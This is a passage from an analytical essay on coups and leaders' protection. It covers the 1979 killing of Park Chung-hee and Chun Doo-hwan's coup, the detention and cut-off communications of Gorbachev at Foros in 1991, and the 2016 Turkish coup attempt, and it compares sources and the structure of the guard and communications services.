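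Neither man helped Kim Jae-gyu in return. Kim Gye-won took the president's body to an army hospital, and later that evening he told Jeong and the defence minister that Kim Jae-gyu had fired the shots. Jeong ordered Kim Jae-gyu's arrest. Shortly after midnight, soldiers lured him out of a meeting on the pretext that the chief of staff wanted to see him, and handed him over to Chun's command.

Kim had recruited four gunmen but no military unit. He had arranged for the army chief to be a short walk from the murder but had not asked for his support, perhaps because asking was too dangerous. Afterwards he could not announce what he had done, because he was still trying to persuade people to act before they found out.

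By killing Park, Kim also lost the chance to capture him and have him sign a decree or read out a resignation. Park's powers passed instead to the prime minister, Choi Kyu-hah, who was elsewhere and had no obligation to Kim.

### Chun's night

Choi became acting president and put Jeong in charge of martial law. Jeong appointed Chun to investigate the murder. One of Chun's rivals, Cha, was dead, and another, Kim, was his prisoner, so two of the services that had kept Chun's own in check had lost their leaders. The investigation gave Chun a reason to question or arrest almost anyone who had been near Gungjeong-dong that night, including Jeong.

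Chun belonged to Hanahoe, a secret society of army officers. By December Jeong was planning to move him and other members to less important posts, and they decided to act first. On the evening of 12 December Chun sent men to arrest Jeong at his official residence, accusing him of involvement in Park's murder. The marines guarding the house exchanged fire with military police on Chun's side, but Chun's men took Jeong away.

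Chun had asked President Choi that evening to approve the arrest, but Choi refused to do so without hearing from the defence minister, Roh Jae-hyun, who had fled with his family to the American base at Yongsan. While Chun's party waited, officers of the Presidential Security Service who were friends of his took over the guard on Choi's residence. Cha's old service thus helped to isolate the president it was supposed to protect, without having to use force against him.

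The regiments by the Blue House also sided with Chun. He and his fellow generals used the 30th Security Group's headquarters as their command post, and the 33rd Security Group joined them. Both units belonged to the Capital Garrison Command, whose commander, Major General Jang Tae-wan, opposed the coup. Jang had held the post for less than a month. When the plotters telephoned to win him over, he called them rebels and threatened to come in a tank and blow their heads off. But his subordinates deserted him, and by morning he was their prisoner.

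The 3rd Special Forces Brigade arrested its own superior, Major General Jeong Byeong-ju, the head of the Special Warfare Command, and killed his aide, Major Kim Oh-rang, in a gunfight. The 1st Special Forces Brigade entered the capital under Park Hee-do, a Hanahoe member. Roh Tae-woo, Chun's military academy classmate, sent a regiment of his 9th Division from near the North Korean border without telling the American general who headed the joint command.

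The government's side still had troops available. With Jeong in custody, his deputy, Yoon Sung-min, took over the army but hesitated to summon them until it was too late. Chun's command could listen to the army's telephone calls, and his officers rang wavering units to talk them out of moving. When the defence minister reappeared, he refused to order the rebels' arrest and approved Jeong's instead. By morning the rebels held the defence ministry and army headquarters, and Choi had signed. American officials disliked the coup but feared a war between Korean factions. One of them remarked, "Nobody wants another Iran," referring to the recent revolution in Tehran.

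The events of that night count against a simple version of the claim that soldiers follow their commander. Jang and Jeong Byeong-ju were commanders, but their troops instead obeyed the colonels and brigadiers directly above them, whose ties to Chun predated Jang's appointment. A ruler who replaces the head of a garrison may therefore do very little to change whom its troops obey. The rebels also had to convince many officers outside their circle that resistance was hopeless, as Singh would expect, and Yoon's hesitation helped them do it.

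Kim needed five armed men, including himself, and a building he controlled to kill Park. To take power, Chun needed regiments in the capital, one or two brigades from outside, friends throughout the officer corps and enough legal cover for waverers to accept the result. Even then he moved in stages, taking over the army in December, extending martial law to the whole country on 17 May 1980 and becoming president only that summer, after Choi resigned. Park died on 26 October because his bodyguards failed to protect him. On 12 December the presidential guards around Choi were useful to Chun, but even if they had resisted, they could hardly have saved the government because the rebels controlled the army.

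### Why did Kim do it?

The simplest explanation is that Kim acted because Cha had humiliated him. The helicopter incident had happened the same day, Kim had complained about Cha before dinner, and he shot Cha first. But Kim did not have to kill Park to be rid of Cha, and he came back with a second gun to make sure Park died.

Kim's poor preparation makes it doubtful that he planned to seize power, although such a plan would explain why he invited Jeong and demanded martial law. His closest aides learned of the planned shooting only half an hour beforehand, and he had no troops or agreed allies, which is remarkable for a former head of army security. Chun's investigators still had an interest in presenting the killing as an attempt to seize power, because a wider conspiracy justified arresting Jeong. A military court sentenced Jeong to ten years in prison in March 1980, and a later court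 cleared him.

Kim maintained that he had acted to end the dictatorship and prevent a massacre. He did warn Park about Busan, and he had some reason to fear that Park would use troops. Edaily's *혁명가인가, 반역자인가* (2026), an article introducing a new book about Kim, recounts that he recorded a half-hour testament the day before his execution and ended it by telling the Korean people to enjoy democracy to the full. But a condemned man has every reason to present himself this way, and for three years Kim had led the agency that did much of the dictatorship's work.

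The motives are compatible. Kim may have believed that Park was about to shoot demonstrators, blamed Cha, whom he hated anyway, and expected to have a large say in what came next. The hurried preparations suggest that he made the decision, or at least acted on it, that afternoon, hoping the army would follow but with no real plan for making it do so.

### The retrial

The courts convicted Kim of murder for the purpose of insurrection and of attempted insurrection, and the government hanged him on 24 May 1980, a week after Chun extended martial law. His family asked for a retrial in 2020. The Seoul High Court agreed to one in February 2025, after finding that military investigators had beaten and tortured him. Prosecutors appealed on 25 February. According to Asia Business Daily's *‘Assassination of Park Chung-hee’ Kim Jae-gyu Retrial Prosecutor's Appeal*, they argued that a retrial was an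 exceptional remedy and that the family had not proved the grounds for it to the necessary standard. The Supreme Court rejected the appeal.

Hearings in Kim Jae-gyu's retrial opened on 16 July 2025, 45 years after his execution (Financial News, *The Man Who Shot the President, Retrial After 45 Years*, 2025). His family told reporters that the original courts had not respected even minimal procedural justice, and called the new trial a chance to correct "the judiciary's worst history" (Financial News, *The Retrial of Late Kim Jae-gyu Begins*, 2025).

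The dispute in Kim's retrial is over whether he committed insurrection, since nobody disputes that he fired the shots. Under Korean law, insurrection requires both a riot and an aim of subverting the constitutional order. His lawyers deny that there was either, according to Seoul Shinmun's *12월 결론 나오는 김재규 재심 주요 쟁점은… 당시 대법 ‘소수의견’ 힘 실리나* (2026). They also point to illegal procedure and gaps in the trial record. Some of the Supreme Court justices who heard the case in 1980 doubted the insurrection charge, and the new court may give their minority opinion more weight.

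Prosecutors have asked the court to dismiss Kim's appeal and uphold his death sentence. According to Seoul Shinmun's *‘10·26 사건’ 김재규 재심 12월 선고* (2026), they cite the two killings, the declaration of martial law and a "revolutionary committee" that they say Kim meant to form. If the judges reject the insurrection charges, they could still find him guilty of ordinary murder. The judges are due to rule on 16 December 2026.

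## Gorbachev's detention at Foros, August 1991

Mikhail Gorbachev's bodyguards in August 1991 belonged to the KGB's Ninth Directorate. Its head, General Yuri Plekhanov, answered to the KGB chairman, Vladimir Kryuchkov, who led the plot against Gorbachev and was planning to impose a state of emergency with or without his consent. The plotters therefore already controlled the leader's guard, unlike Chun's friends in Seoul, who had to take over the guard on the president's residence.

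General Vladimir Medvedev commanded Gorbachev's personal guard. According to Military Review's *Security for the general secretary is not a decree*, the Ninth Directorate wanted an experienced officer who would also suit Gorbachev's wife, Raisa, when it chose him in 1985. Medvedev saw the couple every day for six years, but he still reported to Plekhanov. Gorbachev's safety depended on a single line of command, unlike that of Park Chung-hee, who had surrounded himself with rival services.

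Kryuchkov, the defence minister Dmitry Yazov, the vice-president Gennady Yanaev and five other officials formed a State Committee on the State of Emergency. They wanted to stop a new Union Treaty, due to be signed on 20 August, that would have turned the Soviet Union into a much looser confederation. Gorbachev was on holiday at Zarya, a presidential villa near Foros on the Crimean coast, and planned to fly back to Moscow on 19 August.

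### Plekhanov at the gate

Shortly before 5 p.m. on Sunday 18 August, five black Volgas arrived at Zarya. The guards were not expecting them and kept the gates shut, with a strip of tyre spikes across the road. Clover (2011) writes in *Last days of the USSR begin today* that the gates opened as soon as Plekhanov got out of the first car.

At ten to five, the head of Gorbachev's guard told him that visitors had arrived. Gorbachev asked why the guards had let them in, and the officer replied that Plekhanov was with them. In *Августовский путч* (1991), his short book on the coup, Gorbachev accepts this explanation, because the rules would have kept the group out if Plekhanov had not been there. The guards were therefore following their instructions when they let the plotters in.

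Four men went up to Gorbachev's study without waiting for an invitation: his chief of staff, Valery Boldin; his deputy on the Defence Council, Oleg Baklanov; the party secretary Oleg Shenin; and General Valentin Varennikov. Plekhanov came too, but Gorbachev sent him out. The visitors told Gorbachev to sign a decree on the emergency or hand his powers to Yanaev, and Varennikov told him to resign. Baklanov also suggested that he rest while they did the "dirty work" and then return to Moscow. Gorbachev writes that he refused everything and swore at them as they left.

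Outside, Plekhanov sat on a parapet with Medvedev and Vyacheslav Generalov, Plekhanov's deputy. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign-policy aide, could see them from his office window. After about an hour the delegation drove off. Plekhanov took Medvedev with him to Moscow, and Generalov stayed behind in command. Chernyaev's diary, which the National Security Archive has published, is the fullest account of the next three days from inside the villa.

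People in Moscow at first believed that Medvedev was a prisoner. On the evening of 20 August Sergei Stankevich, an official of the Russian republic's government, announced that the plotters were holding him along with Gorbachev. Tolz and Teague (1991) considered Stankevich's report the most reliable one available when they wrote *USSR--The Circumstances of Gorbachev's Detention* for Radio Liberty the next day. Stankevich was right about much of the blockade, but Chernyaev had seen Medvedev leave on 18 August. Stankevich may have assumed that a president's chief bodyguard would share his captivity.

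Chernyaev calls Medvedev's departure a betrayal, which may be fair. Medvedev wrote in his memoirs that he had immediately recognised the situation as "a Khrushchev variant", meaning a repeat of Khrushchev's removal in 1964, yet he still got into the car. However, he left with his direct superior, Plekhanov, and the diary does not show what Plekhanov said to him or what would have happened if he had refused.

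### Facing outwards and facing inwards

Generalov, who knew Chernyaev from Gorbachev's trips abroad, came to see him that evening and was very polite. He said that he had orders to let nobody out, and that disobeying them would make no difference because border troops stood three rows deep in a half-circle from sea to sea and would stop anyone who left. The road between Sevastopol and Yalta was closed, and three ships were offshore. Men with submachine guns, sent specially and not under Generalov's usual command, guarded the sealed garages that held the president's cars.

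The border troops were also part of the KGB. Gorbachev later found out that a border detachment and a group of patrol ships had been placed directly under Plekhanov and Generalov. Chernyaev and a secretary, Olga Lanina, later recalled that extra soldiers had appeared along the road two or three days before the coup, but they had thought nothing of it. When a driver took Lanina along that road under escort, she counted about sixteen warships through the haze. Stankevich gave the same number in Moscow.

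The guards already protecting Gorbachev were inside this ring. He writes that 32 of them stayed, divided the grounds into sectors and resolved to hold out to the end. Chernyaev counts only five. The figures probably differ because Chernyaev is counting the close bodyguards, while Gorbachev seems to mean the whole security detail at the villa.

Five is the safer estimate of how many guards were actively loyal. Chernyaev describes them standing watch day and night with pistols and small radios, some with submachine guns, and he was sure they would have fought. He thought less of the others. When he went swimming, one guard followed him down the cliff path and phoned in a report, and another did the same the next day. Leonid Proshkin, who investigated the coup for the Soviet prosecutor's office, told Clover that Plekhanov had threatened the 32 guards but that they were "not for, nor against"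 the committee. The authorities arrested none of them afterwards.

The loyal guards and Generalov's men had to share paths. On 19 August a sentry refused to let Chernyaev through to Gorbachev's house. Oleg, one of the personal bodyguards, ran up and ordered the sentry back into his booth, and the sentry obeyed. Nobody seems to have settled who had the right to give orders there.

According to an AFP report in the Oman Observer, *The day Gorbachev was liberated*, Gorbachev said his bodyguards had orders to open fire on anyone who tried to enter the grounds. They repaired old radios so the family could follow the BBC. On 19 August Yanaev told a press conference that Gorbachev was ill, and the people at Zarya began to fear that the plotters would make him ill. The guards then refused the daily food deliveries and lived off the stores. Later they asked the family to stop going to the beach.

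Gorbachev's bodyguards, a few men with light weapons, had no chance of driving him through the border troops to an airfield, and they could not even reach his cars without a fight. They made it dangerous to kill him or carry him off, which may have mattered a lot if anyone was considering it, but there is no good evidence that anyone was.

Around five in the afternoon on 21 August, several official ZIL limousines came down the drive, with Kryuchkov and Yazov among the passengers. Two guards with Kalashnikovs shouted at them to stop, and more stepped out of the bushes. The guards had let Plekhanov in on sight three days earlier, but now they stopped his chief, Kryuchkov, at gunpoint. By then, however, the radio had been reporting for some time that the army was withdrawing its troops, so defying Kryuchkov was much safer than it would have been on the 18th. Oleg's quarrel with the sentry on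 the 19th, when the committee still appeared to be in control, is better evidence of loyalty.

### Prisoner or spectator?

Several plotters have said that Gorbachev was never a prisoner. Vasily Starodubtsev, a member of the committee, told Clover that he and his colleagues had been Gorbachev's "arms and hands". Aleksandr Mikhailov, the KGB's former press chief, says in Diplomaatia's *25 Years After the Moscow Putsch* (2016) that Gorbachev had sanctioned the committee. Boris Yeltsin, who led the resistance in Moscow, supported Gorbachev's version for fifteen years, then said in 2006 that Gorbachev had known everything and waited to see who would win.

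Starodubtsev, Mikhailov and Yeltsin were not at Foros. Starodubtsev also had an obvious motive to say that Gorbachev approved the plot, since that would make him look less like a traitor. Mikhailov admits that he and his colleagues learned of the committee's existence from the news, so his view of what Gorbachev had agreed to is guesswork. Yeltsin and Gorbachev were bitter rivals.

Boldin, who was in the room, recalled that a furious Gorbachev finally said, "To hell with you, do what you want!" and then gave some advice on how to impose emergency rule. Gorbachev also says that he ended the meeting by cursing the plotters. Both men may be describing the same outburst, which Gorbachev meant as a dismissal and Boldin later chose to treat as permission. The advice is harder to explain this way, but only the plotters reported it. If Gorbachev had agreed, it is also hard to see why they left without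 his signature and then told the country he was ill.

Medvedev claimed in his memoirs that a Tupolev-134 aircraft was available to Gorbachev throughout the detention, but Medvedev had left on the first evening and could not have known this at first hand. Stankevich reported that tractors blocked the runway at Belbek, where the plane stood, at four in the morning on 19 August, and that the plane flew to Moscow that evening carrying Tamara Aleksandrova, one of Gorbachev's secretaries. Chernyaev's diary partly supports this account, recording that he asked Generalov on the 19th to send Aleksandrova home and later heard that she had gone on a military flight.

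Chernyaev is the best witness for Gorbachev's side, but his diary needs to be read with some care. He began the Foros entries only on 21 August, and in October he admitted that he had been slightly disingenuous in the version he gave the press, though he insisted that 95 percent of it followed his notebook. Raisa Gorbacheva telephoned to complain that he had invented a remark of hers about Boldin, and he conceded privately that the words might not be exact. He told her he had published because people on all sides were claiming that there had been no blockade, so he had a case to make. But he refused to tidy up the story for the Gorbachevs, and the diary is often rude about both of them. He gave the originals to the National Security Archive in 2004 (Savranskaya and Melyakova, 2011, *The Diary of Anatoly Chernyaev, 1991*).

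By Chernyaev's account, Gorbachev dictated demands on the 19th for an aircraft to Moscow and the return of his communications, which the plotters had cut. That night the family covered the windows of an inner room and used his son-in-law's camera to film him making a statement. They cut up the film, and Raisa wrapped one piece in paper and tape for Chernyaev to smuggle out. He gave it to Lanina, who hid it in her jeans, but Generalov would not let her go to Moscow. The film stayed at Foros until Gorbachev left.

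The undelivered film would have ruined Gorbachev if the plotters had won and found it, although a cynic could call it insurance, since he could produce it if the coup failed. Proshkin, who interviewed Raisa, thought the couple had been in real distress. She told him she had suffered a minor heart attack, and he said they had eaten little for fear of poison.

In 1994 the military section of the Russian Supreme Court concluded that Gorbachev had not been under house arrest because he had never tried to leave. This is a poor argument, because a person can be detained without trying to leave. Generalov had orders to let nobody out, and the president's cars were locked away under armed guard.

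Gorbachev's old ally Alexander Yakovlev was puzzled for years that Gorbachev had not simply left, since "the guards would never have attempted to stop him". Yakovlev may have been right about the bodyguards. But Gorbachev, who protested in writing every morning and evening, never walked up to the gate, so no one knows whether the young border soldiers would have used force against the president of the Soviet Union with his daughter and two small granddaughters beside him.

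It is fairly certain that Gorbachev was confined. The American historian John Dunlop, whom Clover quotes, concluded that Gorbachev had let the coup go ahead while declining to be associated with it, but the evidence does not establish that. The claim that he approved of the plot depends on the accounts of people who needed it to be true. He may have preferred to wait and see what happened in Moscow, but a prisoner might do the same.

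### The president they did not arrest

The plotters seem to have expected Gorbachev to give way, as Khrushchev had. When he refused, they held him and his nuclear briefcase, but he had signed nothing. They had to claim that he was too ill to govern, and Yanaev did so on television with trembling hands. Gorbachev says that two doctors later showed him a note about the diagnosis they had been pressed to supply, a disturbance of the blood supply to his brain on 16 August, when he had been working on the treaty.

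Yeltsin was a bigger problem for the plotters. In June, 57 percent of voters had elected him president of the Russian republic, by far the largest part of the Soviet Union, so he had a claim to authority that did not come from Gorbachev or the party. On the morning of 19 August he was at his country house outside Moscow. Gennady Burbulis, his secretary of state, writes in a memoir excerpted by the history website HNN that he rushed over and found Yeltsin's closest associates gathering there, including the head of the Russian government and the acting chairman of the Russian parliament. One raid could have caught most of the people who went on to organise the resistance.

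The plotters had at least considered detaining Yeltsin, although Russian Life's *August 1991 Coup Attempt* (2016) says they did not think of it and Yazov said in 1997 that nobody had planned to. Baklanov told Gorbachev on 18 August that Yeltsin was under arrest, then corrected himself and said that he soon would be. Clover reports that a KGB team was waiting in the woods near the house where Yeltsin was staying but chose not to seize him, and that he drove past the team to the White House, the Russian parliament building.

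Outside the Russian parliament building, Yeltsin climbed onto a tank and called for a return to constitutional order. Soviet state television, which the committee was supposed to control, broadcast this. Soldiers and officials who were unsure which side would win could see the Russian president free and defiant in central Moscow, while the committee could not show them Gorbachev. Russian Life estimates that by midday on the 20th, more than 150,000 people had come out against the coup in Moscow and 250,000 in Leningrad.

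The army was already reluctant to act against civilians. Troops had killed civilians in Tbilisi in 1989 and in Vilnius in January 1991, and the politicians had let the commanders take the blame. A few weeks before the coup, Yeltsin had asked Pavel Grachev, commander of the airborne forces, whether he could count on Grachev's men if there was a putsch. Yeltsin's people also kept in touch with Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, the head of the air force. Both generals became important allies. In Leningrad, the district commander promised the mayor that no troops would enter the city.

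By the early hours of 21 August the committee felt it could rely only on the KGB's Alpha Group, a counter-terrorist unit that had taken part in the Vilnius attack. Clover writes that Alpha did not carry out an order to storm the White House. Siegelbaum, in *The August Coup*, writes that soldiers and elite KGB units refused to fire on the crowds or disperse them, and Savranskaya (2011), in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*, calls the disobedience of key army units decisive.

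Yazov and Mikhailov tell it differently. Yazov called the coup "complete improvisation" and denied any plan to storm the building. Mikhailov remembers KGB officers playing chess and watching television because nobody gave them anything to do, and says the service did not even recall those on holiday. After the coup failed, a great many officers also had reason to say they had refused an order, even if they had never received one. Mikhailov's remark that a soldier does not treat a verbal order as an order could reconcile the two accounts. If the committee gave its instructions verbally and nobody would sign for them, a commander could do nothing that night without quite mutinying.

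The British ambassador, Rodric Braithwaite, woke at six on 21 August to pouring rain, which he thought would help the plotters by keeping crowds away. In his diary, which openDemocracy published as *The dog days of the Soviet Union (2)*, he noted that nobody had yet stormed the White House. Three young men had died during the night in a clash with armoured vehicles on Moscow's Garden Ring. Mikhailov recalls that KGB headquarters sent its staff home at about four in the morning, and Yazov ordered the tanks out of the city.

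Foros is the main counterexample to the idea that whoever holds the leader wins. Kryuchkov controlled the Ninth Directorate completely enough to capture Gorbachev in an afternoon without a shot. But his men did not seize Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who still had a parliament, a telephone and access to foreign television crews. In Beijing in 1976, the plotters had seized all four of their rivals and the broadcasting station on the same night.

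A different choice by Gorbachev's bodyguards probably would not have changed the result. If all 32 had sided with Generalov, Gorbachev would have been in more danger, but Yeltsin would still have stood on a tank in Moscow to oppose the coup. The border troops would still have surrounded the villa if the guards had kept Plekhanov out on 18 August. The guards might have mattered more if Gorbachev had been in Moscow, where he could have reached the cameras after a short drive.

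Gorbachev depended on other people's soldiers even for his release. On the evening of 21 August the Russian vice-president, Alexander Rutskoi, arrived at Zarya with forty armed lieutenant colonels. He told Gorbachev not to use the presidential aircraft, because the plotters had come on it, and offered his own plane instead. At the airfield Gorbachev got out beside the presidential aircraft as a decoy, then got back into the car and went on to Rutskoi's plane, several kilometres away. Yeltsin's officers presented arms as he boarded.

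## Cutting a leader's communications, from Foros to Ankara in 2016

When Gorbachev heard that Plekhanov had brought visitors to Zarya, he tried to telephone Kryuchkov, according to Clover, but the line was dead.

A ruler without a telephone cannot order loyal units to help him, and commanders who would rather wait have an excuse to do nothing. Other people can announce that he is ill or has resigned, and he cannot contradict them. Officers guessing who will win may take his silence for defeat. Isolation suits plotters who hope to bargain, because they can reconnect a ruler who agrees to sign what they want. Khrushchev's opponents controlled his telephones in 1964 and never had to arrest him.

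### Who cut the lines at Foros

The time when Gorbachev's communications were cut on 18 August 1991 is well established. At half past four he was discussing a speech by telephone with his aide Georgy Shakhnazarov. At 4.32 the officers in charge of his nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for authorising a nuclear strike, lost their connection. Gorbachev writes in his book on the coup that at about ten to five he tried five telephones, then the internal line, and found them all dead. Chernyaev recorded in his diary, published by the National Security Archive, that he found his office telephones dead at about five.

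It is less certain who gave the order. The KGB's government communications service, headed by A. G. Beda, ran the leaders' special lines. Writing for *Moscow News*, Baranovsky (1991) printed a log of the service's orders in *The Soviet Government's Special Communications System During the Putsch*, without explaining how he got it. The first entry is from 5.55 p.m., more than an hour after the telephones at Zarya went dead. At that point Beda ordered his staff to route the lines linking Yalta and Foros with Kiev, Simferopol and Sevastopol through a manual switchboard, so that an operator had to connect each call. This looks like a second step to close off other routes. The first order probably came from Kryuchkov, Beda's superior, but the log does not confirm it. Five bodies investigated the coup, and four worked in secret, according to the introduction to *Supreme Soviet Investigation of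 the 1991 Coup*.

The communications service also tried to pass Gorbachev's callers to his replacement, Yanaev. President George Bush called at 10.02 p.m. on 19 August and asked for Gorbachev. Beda's deputy, Volkov, suggested that he speak to Yanaev instead, and the Americans refused. The next day Volkov made the same offer to the French president, François Mitterrand, who eventually asked a Moscow telephone operator whether she had any news of Gorbachev. If either president had accepted, the plotters could have announced that a Western leader was dealing with Yanaev.

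They were less thorough with Yeltsin, and cutting his special lines achieved very little because they did not have him in custody. Beda ordered the lines cut only at 3.14 p.m. on 19 August, hours after tanks had entered Moscow. When Bush tried to reach Yeltsin on the 20th, Volkov forbade the connection, and Washington was told that nobody could locate Yeltsin's telephone. Bush spoke to him that day anyway, and Savranskaya has published a memorandum of the conversation.

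### A radio and a home video

News could still reach the family at Zarya. The plotters had disabled the television aerial and the electronics built into the rooms, but the guards got a television working with bits of wire. Gorbachev's son-in-law, Anatoly, also had a pocket Sony radio with failing batteries, and the family huddled round it to hear the BBC. They learned that Yeltsin was resisting, but they could not tell him that Gorbachev was well and had refused to sign.

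The home video was meant to solve that problem. Gorbachev mentions four recordings, while Chernyaev heard of two versions and a separate statement by the president's doctor. We know the film existed because Olga Lanina, a secretary on the president's staff, brought a piece of it back to Moscow and Gorbachev displayed it at a press conference. Lanina was supposed to take it to Chernyaev's wife, who would pass it to the journalist Alexander Bovin through his wife. Raisa said other copies had already gone out, but none seems to have reached the public before the coup collapsed.

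Generalov would not let Lanina fly to Moscow but offered her a telephone call home. A driver took her about twenty kilometres to the government exchange at Mukhalatka, where a KGB signaller sat opposite her, ready to cut her off if she said too much. She burst into tears, and her escorts would not let her ring Chernyaev's wife. Anatoly Lukyanov, the chairman of the Soviet parliament, who went to prison after the coup, later claimed that there was a working telephone in the room next to Chernyaev's office. Chernyaev asks why, in that case, anyone would have driven Lanina twenty kilometres to make a call.

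### The telephone in the car

A more serious challenge to Gorbachev's account concerns his limousine, which had its own communications, separate from the villa's lines. According to Sputnik's *Moscow Marks 30th Anniversary of Last Ditch Attempt by Communist Hardliners* (2021), Generalov later said that the car's secure telephone still worked and that Gorbachev could have called anyone but refused. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but Clover also writes that the telephones in the car and the guardhouse were working.

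The telephone may well have worked. When the plotters returned to Zarya on 21 August, Chernyaev warned Gorbachev that their cars had independent communications, and Gorbachev told a bodyguard to keep the passengers away from them. But Generalov had told Chernyaev on the first evening that the president's garages were sealed and under armed guard. Gorbachev could have reached the telephone only if the guards had let him in or his own bodyguards had fought them. Generalov did not mention the sealed garages in his later claim, at least as Sputnik reports it.

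Clover also cites a 2006 account by the parliamentary deputy Alexander Khinshtein, in which Gorbachev called the Kazakh leader Nursultan Nazarbayev and his own adviser Arkady Volsky during the detention. Gorbachev says that he spoke to Volsky on 18 August, before the lines were cut, and to Nazarbayev on 17 August and again on the evening of the 21st. Someone may have misremembered the dates. But in Khinshtein's account Gorbachev told Volsky that he was not really sick, which would have been an odd thing to say before anyone had announced that he was. Baranovsky's log lists no call out of Foros. The calls remain unproven, and there is much stronger evidence that the villa's ordinary and government lines were dead.

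### The nuclear briefcase

Three officers were on duty with the nuclear briefcase in a building about 100 metres from Gorbachev's house. They learned from an emergency signal that they had lost contact, and their television went blank. Generalov ordered them to stay put and keep quiet, and the KGB would not let the relief shift in. This account comes from The Moscow Times' *Whose Nuclear Button?*, which follows the findings of Valentin Stepankov, the Russian prosecutor who interviewed the officers involved.

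The communications failure caused no panic in Moscow. Viktor Boldyrev, the duty officer at the General Staff, learned of it after five o'clock, asked someone to look into it and went home. The next morning he heard that a landslide had caused it. He could stay calm because the briefcase sent only an authorisation, while commanders held the separate codes that made it physically possible to fire missiles. Stepankov concluded that the top generals of the army and the KGB controlled the nuclear forces.

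The defence minister, Yazov, had a second briefcase, and the chief of the General Staff, Mikhail Moiseyev, had a third. Moiseyev told an Italian newspaper that he had made all three useless by changing the codes during the coup. If he did, the plotters could not have used Gorbachev's codes either. But Moiseyev was defending his own conduct, and the claim appears to rest on his word.

The briefcase probably left Foros on the evening of 19 August. Generalov mentioned to Chernyaev that day that a military aircraft would take communications equipment and signallers to Moscow. Chernyaev guessed what the equipment was, and later learned that the General Staff had recalled the officers with the briefcase. Russian Life reports that Boldin took it on the 18th, but that conflicts with the officers' testimony and Generalov's remark. The episode worried US Senator Sam Nunn, who asked Gorbachev about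 it in Moscow on 2 September and was not reassured, according to the National Security Archive (2021).

Boldyrev's reaction may matter more to the coup than the codes do. When the General Staff lost contact with the commander-in-chief, its duty officer treated it as a fault on the line. Plotters can isolate a ruler for hours if losing contact with him does not alert anyone outside their control.

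### Reconnection

At 1.04 p.m. on 21 August, Beda restored Yeltsin's line. A few minutes later he ordered his staff to cut those of Yazov, Kryuchkov and Yanaev. He used the plotters' own method against them once they were losing, much as Singh's theory would predict.

When the plotters arrived at Zarya that afternoon, Gorbachev refused to speak to them until he had his telephones back. They told him it would take a long time, and he replied that he would wait. Once the lines were working, he spoke to Yeltsin first. Bush, who was in Maine, got through at 12.19 p.m. local time, early evening in Crimea. He told reporters that Gorbachev sounded "buoyant" (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991).

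Gorbachev told Moiseyev that he was dismissing Yazov and that the troops must return to their bases. He ordered the Kremlin's commandant to keep the plotters out and told the commander of the Kremlin regiment to obey only the commandant. He also says he had the plotters' telephones disconnected, although by Baranovsky's timings Beda had already cut the three most important that afternoon.

With a few calls, Gorbachev had resumed command of forces he could not have reached that morning. They obeyed partly because the coup had already failed. The same calls would probably not have worked as smoothly on the 19th, but Moiseyev and the others would at least have had to refuse their president directly.

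### Turkey, July 2016

On the evening of 15 July 2016, part of the Turkish army tried to overthrow President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was on holiday in Marmaris, on the south-west coast. Soldiers blocked the bridges over the Bosphorus, jets flew low over Ankara, and officers seized the chief of the general staff, Hulusi Akar. Shortly after midnight, soldiers at TRT, the state broadcaster, forced a presenter to read a statement saying that the armed forces had taken control of the country.

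Erdoğan answered within half an hour. Hande Fırat, a journalist at the private channel CNN Türk, reached him by video call and held her phone up to the camera. He told people to go to the squares and airports. The picture was tiny, but viewers could see that he was alive, free and unwilling to resign. Commandos raided his hotel later that night and killed two policemen, but he had already left for Istanbul, where he appeared before supporters at the airport.

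The plotters tried to silence the broadcasters by attacking the country's main satellite station, outside Ankara. Soldiers also entered CNN Türk's building, but only about three hours after the call. The plotters never controlled the mobile companies. A government in full control can shut down mobile internet, as Moscow's shutdowns in 2026 showed, but Turkey's plotters were still fighting for the capital.

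The effect of the broadcast is hard to measure. The prime minister, Binali Yıldırım, had already denounced the coup in a phone call aired on television, and the commander of the First Army in Istanbul, Ümit Dündar, also came out against it. Police were fighting the plotters, and most of the army had not joined them. The broadcast probably strengthened the existing resistance by bringing many more civilians into the streets and giving hesitant officers a reason to stay out of the coup. About 250 people died, not counting the plotters.

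Part of Erdoğan's own guard sided with the plotters. The Presidential Guard Regiment, an army unit of about 2,500 soldiers, protected presidential buildings and performed ceremonies, while his close bodyguards came from the police. Men from the regiment occupied TRT, and one of its officers, Lieutenant Colonel Ümit Gençer, had the presenter read the statement. The authorities detained nearly 300 of the regiment's members, and on 23 July Yıldırım announced that the government would disband it. TRT's staff saw the soldiers who took over their building, but much of the evidence about the regiment comes from trials held during a huge purge, so claims about what individual soldiers knew deserve caution.

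Erdoğan's police bodyguards stayed with him. If they had changed sides, they could have taken his telephone, leaving him unable to use the mobile network. Yeltsin and Erdoğan could still address the public because nobody had seized them, whereas at Foros the plotters controlled both Gorbachev and his telephone lines.

### Who owns the lines now

In 1991 the Ninth Directorate and Beda's communications service were separate parts of the KGB. After the coup, Gorbachev removed both from the KGB. Government communications passed to a new body, soon named the Federal Agency for Government Communications and Information (FAPSI), and the guards became a separate service, the predecessor of the FSO. In March 2003 Vladimir Putin abolished FAPSI and divided it among several agencies. The president's lines went to the FSO, which had fully absorbed the communications service by the following year and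 now both guards the Russian president and carries his official calls.

China's arrangement is harder to determine from outside. The party's General Office has managed the leaders' encrypted telephones as well as their guards, so its director has authority over both, as Wang Dongxing did in 1976. The army's communications troops may run some of the equipment, and there is little reliable information about who could physically cut off a leader's communications today.

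Putting a ruler's guards in charge of his communications protects him from a rival who controls only his telephones, but it also lets one disloyal commander both confine and silence him. Suppose the head of the guards and the head of communications would each join a plot with probability $p$, independently of the other, and that plotters need both services to isolate the ruler completely. They can recruit both with probability $p^2$ when the services are separate, and $p$ when one person heads both. But the chance that the ruler faces at least one traitor is $2p-p^2$ with separate services and only $p$ with a merged one. If $p$ is 0.1, separating the services cuts the risk of complete isolation from 10 percent to 1 percent but raises the risk of at least one traitor from 10 percent to 19 percent.

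Dividing these duties between two services helps only if their chiefs have different superiors, or report separately to the ruler, and would hesitate to approach each other about a plot. In 1991 Plekhanov and Beda headed different services, but both answered to Kryuchkov, so the division gave Gorbachev almost no protection. Russia came closer to meeting these conditions between 1991 and 2003. Since then, a plotter who wanted to cut off the president's official lines would have had to start with the FSO, the service most likely to report him, but if he won over its director, he would not also need someone at FAPSI, as he would have before 2003.

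## China's Central Guard Bureau from 1977 to Xi Jinping

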